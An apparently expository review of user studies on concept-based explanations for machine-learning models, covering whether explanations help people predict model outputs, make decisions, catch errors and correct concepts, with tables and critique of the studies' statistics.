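Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. An official might predict perfectly that a model will call every unlit village poor, and still be no better at finding the poor ones. Al-Shedivat and colleagues ran none of these tests on contextual explanation networks. They found a faulty variable in the hospital data by inspecting the weights themselves, but they had built the model, so this doesn't show that other people could do the same.

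Papers on medical models often offer less than any of the four. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), one radiologist rated whether the concepts, reasoning and final category made sense in 20 breast-imaging cases. The "clinical interpretability" section of *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) relies on two radiologists' agreement that heat maps covered the intended findings. Such ratings can expose nonsensical explanations, but a plausible explanation may still not help a doctor catch a wrong diagnosis.

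### Predicting the model's output

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant looked at ten photographs and tried to work out which of four scene types a network had predicted for each one. Three groups ticked the concepts they could see from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and the interface turned their ticks into a score for each scene type. A fourth group saw example images of each scene type instead.

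| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised (%) | Output predicted correctly (%) | Median time per image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Example images | not applicable | 60.0 | 11.6 |

For the concept groups, the prediction is the scene with the highest score. The team used only photographs for which the correct ticks would give the network's answer, so perfect recognition would have made 100 per cent of predictions match. People fell more than a third short of that because they missed concepts or ticked absent ones.

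People did little better with concepts than with examples. The largest lead was 4.8 points, and individual results varied so much that its standard error is about 7 points if the groups were of similar size. The study therefore doesn't show whether concepts help or hurt in this task, but people clearly took longer with them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend limiting explanations to 32 concepts. They base this on a separate question about preferences, in which participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts after seeing how many of the network's predictions each explained correctly. Only 6 per cent chose 64, while 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32. The study gives weaker support for 32 as a limit on what people can handle. Participants were worse at recognising concepts with 16 than with 8, their performance at prediction hardly changed between 8 and 32, and nobody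 attempted the task with more than 32. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and the team notes that a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list.

In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, Zhang and Lim (2021) looked for concepts that match how people perceive things. Their network recognises emotions in voice recordings and produces explanations based on six cues, such as loudness, shrillness and speaking rate. An explanation can be, for instance, that a voice is shriller than it would be if the speaker were sad. It can also include a recording of the same actor saying the same sentence with another emotion, or a saliency map that highlights the moments that mattered most.

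The researchers recruited 175 people online and excluded 14 who never played a recording. Participants had to name one of eight emotions without seeing the network's answer, and were scored on how much confidence they placed in the correct one. Those who got both the comparison recordings and the cues did significantly better than those given no explanation (p = 0.0007). Comparison recordings alone gave a weaker result (p = 0.016), which missed the strict significance threshold of 0.005. The saliency map didn't help, and neither did all three explanations together.

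These results favour explanations in familiar terms, but they don't show how much the cues themselves helped, because the reported tests compare each explanation only with no explanation. The recordings may also have helped as reference sounds. In an earlier think-aloud study with 14 people, one participant found the cues "too abstract to use for comparison", and others preferred just to listen.

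The conditions were also favourable. The network could generate its own comparison voices, but a classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7 per cent of them, so Zhang and Lim used real recordings by the same actors. Such recordings wouldn't be available for a new speaker. They also selected cases in which the network was right and its explanation coherent. This made predicting the network's output the same task as finding the right answer, so the study couldn't test whether anyone would notice when the network was wrong.

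### The choice of concepts and photographs

It makes sense to check whether a network could have used a concept before asking whether people understand it. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well models learn concepts with how well they learn the classes those concepts explain. They used normalised average precision, which is higher when a model ranks images that show a given concept or class above images that don't, and which adjusts for how common that concept or class is. For everyday scenes, the median was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for scene types. For the bird data, it was 2.3 per cent for concepts and 65.9 per cent for species.

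One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs, the explanation "it is a bathroom because there is a bathtub" may reverse the actual order. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the scene scores came from a network trained on scenes, while the concept scores came from linear models on top of a network trained for another purpose. But using features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, so the choice of features probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

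Post hoc concept explanations also depend on a probe data set, a collection of images with concept labels that researchers use to find out which concepts go with which outputs. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same network with two such collections, ADE20k and Pascal:

| Network's prediction | Main concepts with ADE20k | Main concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
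| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |

Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images, which may be why a dog helps to explain a cornfield in one case and not in the other. The choice of probe images also affected labels for individual neurons. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from the two collections, such as "pool table" from one and "horse" from the other. A user would see only one of these explanations and have no reason to suspect that different photographs would have produced another. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using probe images that resemble the network's training data.

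### Deciding with the model's help

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether concepts improve decisions. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 classified sparrows as one of two species. Each participant judged ten items with one of four kinds of support, assigned at random. The bottleneck models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows, and were right about eight of the ten items.

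| Support | Accuracy on emails (%) | Accuracy on sparrows (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Model's answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

In the email study, every kind of support was significantly better than none, while in the sparrow study only the two versions with concepts were. However, concepts did not produce significantly higher overall accuracy than the model's answer alone in either study. The best groups scored only three percentage points above the 80 per cent that a participant could have reached by always accepting the model's answer.

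Bogani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that bottleneck models can improve on uninterpretable support. For overall accuracy, their evidence comes from the sparrow study, after they removed the 30 of 86 people with editable concepts who never edited one. The rest were 86 per cent accurate, compared with 79 per cent for people shown only the model's answer, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). Removing people for what they did during the study undoes the random assignment, since those who edited may have been more careful anyway. The team replies that the same exclusion made no difference with emails. But careful people could still have had an advantage with sparrows, where inspecting a photograph closely helps.

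The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from doctors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists classified 16 skin images as melanomas or harmless moles. Receiving detailed explanations in dermatological terms from an AI system, rather than no explanations, raised their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two diagnoses) by a statistically significant 2.8 percentage points. Eye tracking suggested that the doctors worked harder when they disagreed with the system.

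These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the studies by Bogani and colleagues, people shown concepts scored two to four points higher than people shown only the answer, similar to the 2.8-point difference among dermatologists. With about 90 people per group and ten items each, the standard error of such a difference is nearly two points, even ignoring differences between people, so a real benefit of three points could easily have gone undetected. Explanations may therefore improve decisions slightly, but a large general benefit looks unlikely.

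*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain in a simpler task. In the study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a bottleneck model. Showing them the concepts, such as the total value of their cards, raised the share of correct moves from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent with an accurate model and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent with a less accurate one. The combined effect was significant (p = 0.042 in a one-tailed test, which looks only for an improvement), but each group had only 13 people. The accurate model chose the right move 98.9 per cent of the time in its own tests, so players would probably have done better still by always following its advice.

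Some clinicians may prefer seeing a system's predictions to having them explained in detail. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a clinical project whose developers expected to need LIME or similar methods, but the clinicians didn't ask for detailed explanations. They used a graph of the system's predictions in five-second windows, which showed when the system had predicted something but not why. They could compare the graph with their own judgement, and they took it into account even when they disagreed with it. The developers concluded that the graph was the most effective way to create trust and support decisions.

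### Noticing errors and trusting wrong answers

An explanation can make people more accurate when the model is right and less accurate when the model is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found this in experiments with about 100 people per condition. On two of the three tasks, explaining the model's preferred answer made people's decisions worse when that answer was wrong. On one of those tasks, people did about as well overall when they saw only the model's confidence as when they also saw an explanation.

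The email study was more encouraging. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only its answer (p = 0.047). This is the clearest evidence from Bogani and colleagues that concepts help people reject a model's wrong answers, although each participant saw only two such emails. The interface may have helped people question the model's answer, because it showed all six concepts, including those the model had not detected and those that pointed to the other answer, rather than only those that supported the prediction.

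The benefit was inconsistent. In the email study, people who could edit the concepts showed no significant advantage on cases the model got wrong. With sparrows, people did significantly better than unaided judgement only on photographs that the model had classified correctly.

Doctors can also accept wrong answers that come with explanations. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians about several kinds of explanation for medical images, including written reports and boxes around suspicious areas. Of the physicians, 88 per cent agreed that an AI system should explain its diagnosis. Across all the kinds of explanation, half trusted false diagnoses. The explanations were not enough to prevent this misplaced trust, but they may not have caused it, because the physicians might have believed a diagnosis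 without an explanation just as often.

Higher trust is a poor measure of success, because it is welcome only where the system is right. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) studied explanations in dermatologists' own terms in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. These explanations increased trust and confidence among 116 clinicians, according to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. In the studies by Bogani and colleagues, overall trust did not differ significantly between the kinds of support. People who edited concepts rated the model slightly lower on one of eight questions, whether it could do better than a human novice. Since the model was wrong about two items in ten, a little less trust may have been appropriate.

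Medical models can reach the right diagnosis through wrongly predicted concepts, and *ReCAP* (2026) gives examples. A doctor who checks only the diagnosis will miss these errors, while a doctor who reads the concepts may learn something false about the patient. *ReCAP* therefore aims for explanations that are short enough to review, with every stated finding matching the image.

### Correcting concepts

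Unlike the simulated users of Koh and colleagues, real users have to find the wrong concepts before they can correct them. In the scene study, people missed more than a quarter of the concepts present even when given a list of eight, so their corrections would add new errors.

Bogani and colleagues recorded what people changed. "Wrong" in the table means that a concept value differed from the label in the data.

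| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| People who never changed a concept (%) | 36 | 35 |
| Wrong concept values changed (%) | 22 | 33 |
| Right concept values changed (%) | 9 | 5 |
| Accuracy on items with changes (%) | 82 | 88 |
| Accuracy on items without changes (%) | 83 | 79 |

People were more likely to change a wrong value than a right one, but they left most wrong values alone. There were also many more right values to change by mistake. With emails, participants made an average of 6.9 changes to the 60 values they saw. The rates in the table imply that about 2.5 of these changes were to wrong values and 4.4 to right ones. With sparrows, the average of 9.6 changes implies about eight to wrong values and two to right ones, if nobody changed the same value twice. This would explain why editing was associated with better decisions about sparrows but not about emails. People can see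 a striped chest in a photograph, but they can reasonably disagree about whether an email creates time pressure.

The sparrow photographs were also easier to check than most. The team chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible, and it verified the species-level labels by hand.

There is not yet clear evidence that correcting a model's concepts helps clinicians. Furby and colleagues asked 12 dermatology doctors, consultants and trainees to diagnose ten skin images each, using a model that had 22 concepts and was right about seven of the ten images. The seven participants who changed concepts were 78.6 per cent accurate, compared with 78.0 per cent for the five who did not. The study was far too small to rule out a useful effect. It also had no comparison group that worked without the model or saw only its diagnosis, so it cannot show whether the model helped.

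Their changes mostly improved the concepts' accuracy or left it unchanged, but generally didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model gave weight to different concepts than the clinicians did. If so, a doctor might correct a finding that matters medically but has little effect on the model's diagnosis.

The clinicians agreed with the model's first answer on 65.6 per cent of the images where they changed concepts, and on 81.8 per cent of the others. The lower figure is close to the model's 70 per cent accuracy, and Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that interventions help people trust the model to the right degree. But clinicians probably changed concepts when they already had doubts, which could also explain the lower agreement. And agreeing with the model 70 per cent of the time is useful only if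 clinicians agree with it when it is right.

In the blackjack games, by contrast, people who changed concepts agreed with the model more often (in 86.7 per cent of cases, compared with 77.1 per cent) but were not significantly more accurate. Furby and colleagues see a risk that people will trust the model too much. Their measure counts agreement with any answer the model gave along the way. Agreement with its first answer was almost the same in both groups, so the increase came from answers the model gave after the player had changed its concepts. A person who enters their own beliefs and gets back the answer they expected may mistake it for a second opinion.

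Corrections have worked better in other settings. Furby and colleagues cite a recommender system whose users could edit the concepts that described their interests. These edits improved the accuracy of its recommendations by 20 to 47 per cent. Users know their own interests best, so their corrections are likely to be right. In other work they cite, having people remove misleading concepts from a model worked better than removing concepts at random and almost as well as retraining. People need to make such a correction only once, whereas a doctor who corrects individual cases has to keep looking for errors. In their 2025 survey, Sinha and Zhang still call the effectiveness of human interventions an open question.

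### Length and stability

Explanations can easily contain more concepts than people are willing to read. The two main weight vectors in the Ugandan model have 58 and 60 non-zero weights, well above the 32 concepts that most participants in the scene study accepted as a maximum. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts to limit mental effort.

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) measures the length and stability of explanations. The method explains a network that distinguishes teapots from vases, treating the network's internal units as concepts. It compares each image with the most similar image of the other class and lists the concepts that occur in only one of the two. It then ranks the concepts by their contribution to the prediction and divides them into four groups, each with a quarter of the total contribution. The median explanation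 had about 17 concepts in the strongest group, followed by 40, 78 and 100 in the weaker ones.

The paper's conclusion that more relevant concepts lead to shorter explanations largely follows from how the concepts are grouped. When they are sorted by contribution, largest first, the first quarter of the total always needs the fewest concepts because each one contributes more. The more useful result is that even the strongest group typically contained 17 concepts, and naming them is optional in this method.

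To test stability, the researchers altered the images and compared the lengths of the explanations. Turning the images upside down changed the length significantly only in the group with the weakest concepts. Rotating them by 10 degrees did so only in the other three groups, and adding random noise did so in all four. According to the paper's results section, noise made the explanations shorter, but according to its discussion, noise made them longer. The signs of the test statistics support the discussion.

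However, length is a weak measure of stability, because two explanations can each have 17 concepts and share none of them. A doctor who photographs the same mole twice at slightly different angles would want the same reasons both times. The researchers did not check which concepts changed, and they did not test people.

### When the explanation changes from case to case

One way to shorten explanations is to choose the concepts separately for each case. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, pass each concept score through a gate:

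gate output = max(0, score − threshold)

The model learns a threshold for each concept and ignores any concept whose score falls below it. On ImageNet, an average of 21 out of 3,000 concepts remained. Accuracy was 79.0 per cent, compared with 79.6 per cent without the thresholds and 80.9 per cent for the original network. On birds, 81 out of 200 concepts remained. People in the scene study took about 1.4 seconds per concept with the longest list. At that speed, checking 81 concepts for one photograph would take nearly two minutes.

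Even when the explanation for each image lists only a few concepts, users may need to learn many concepts overall. Someone who reviews hundreds of ImageNet explanations may encounter many of the 3,000 concepts, but see most of them too rarely to learn what they usually respond to. Schrodi and colleagues extract the concepts without labels, so users would also have to work out what each one means.

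The weights on the remaining concepts are at least the same for every image, so experience with one case can help with the next. Furby and colleagues saw signs of such learning. Their participants generally changed fewer concepts as the sessions went on, apparently because they had explored how the model reacted. (With wrongly predicted blackjack concepts, they kept making about two changes per hand.)

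A context encoder can undermine this kind of learning, because an official has to read the weights again for every village. A small dictionary makes the learning easier. With the two main Ugandan vectors, the official would only have to learn two sets of weights and check which one applies to each village.

No one has tested whether this is easy enough. The bottleneck models of Bogani and colleagues and of Furby and colleagues, and the concept explanations of Ramaswamy and colleagues, all used fixed weights. A direct test would show two groups the same villages and survey answers, giving one group fixed weights and the other generated weights. It would then measure how quickly and accurately people predict the model's answer, and how often they notice when it is wrong. Generated weights would have to improve the model's accuracy enough to make up for any extra mistakes its users make.
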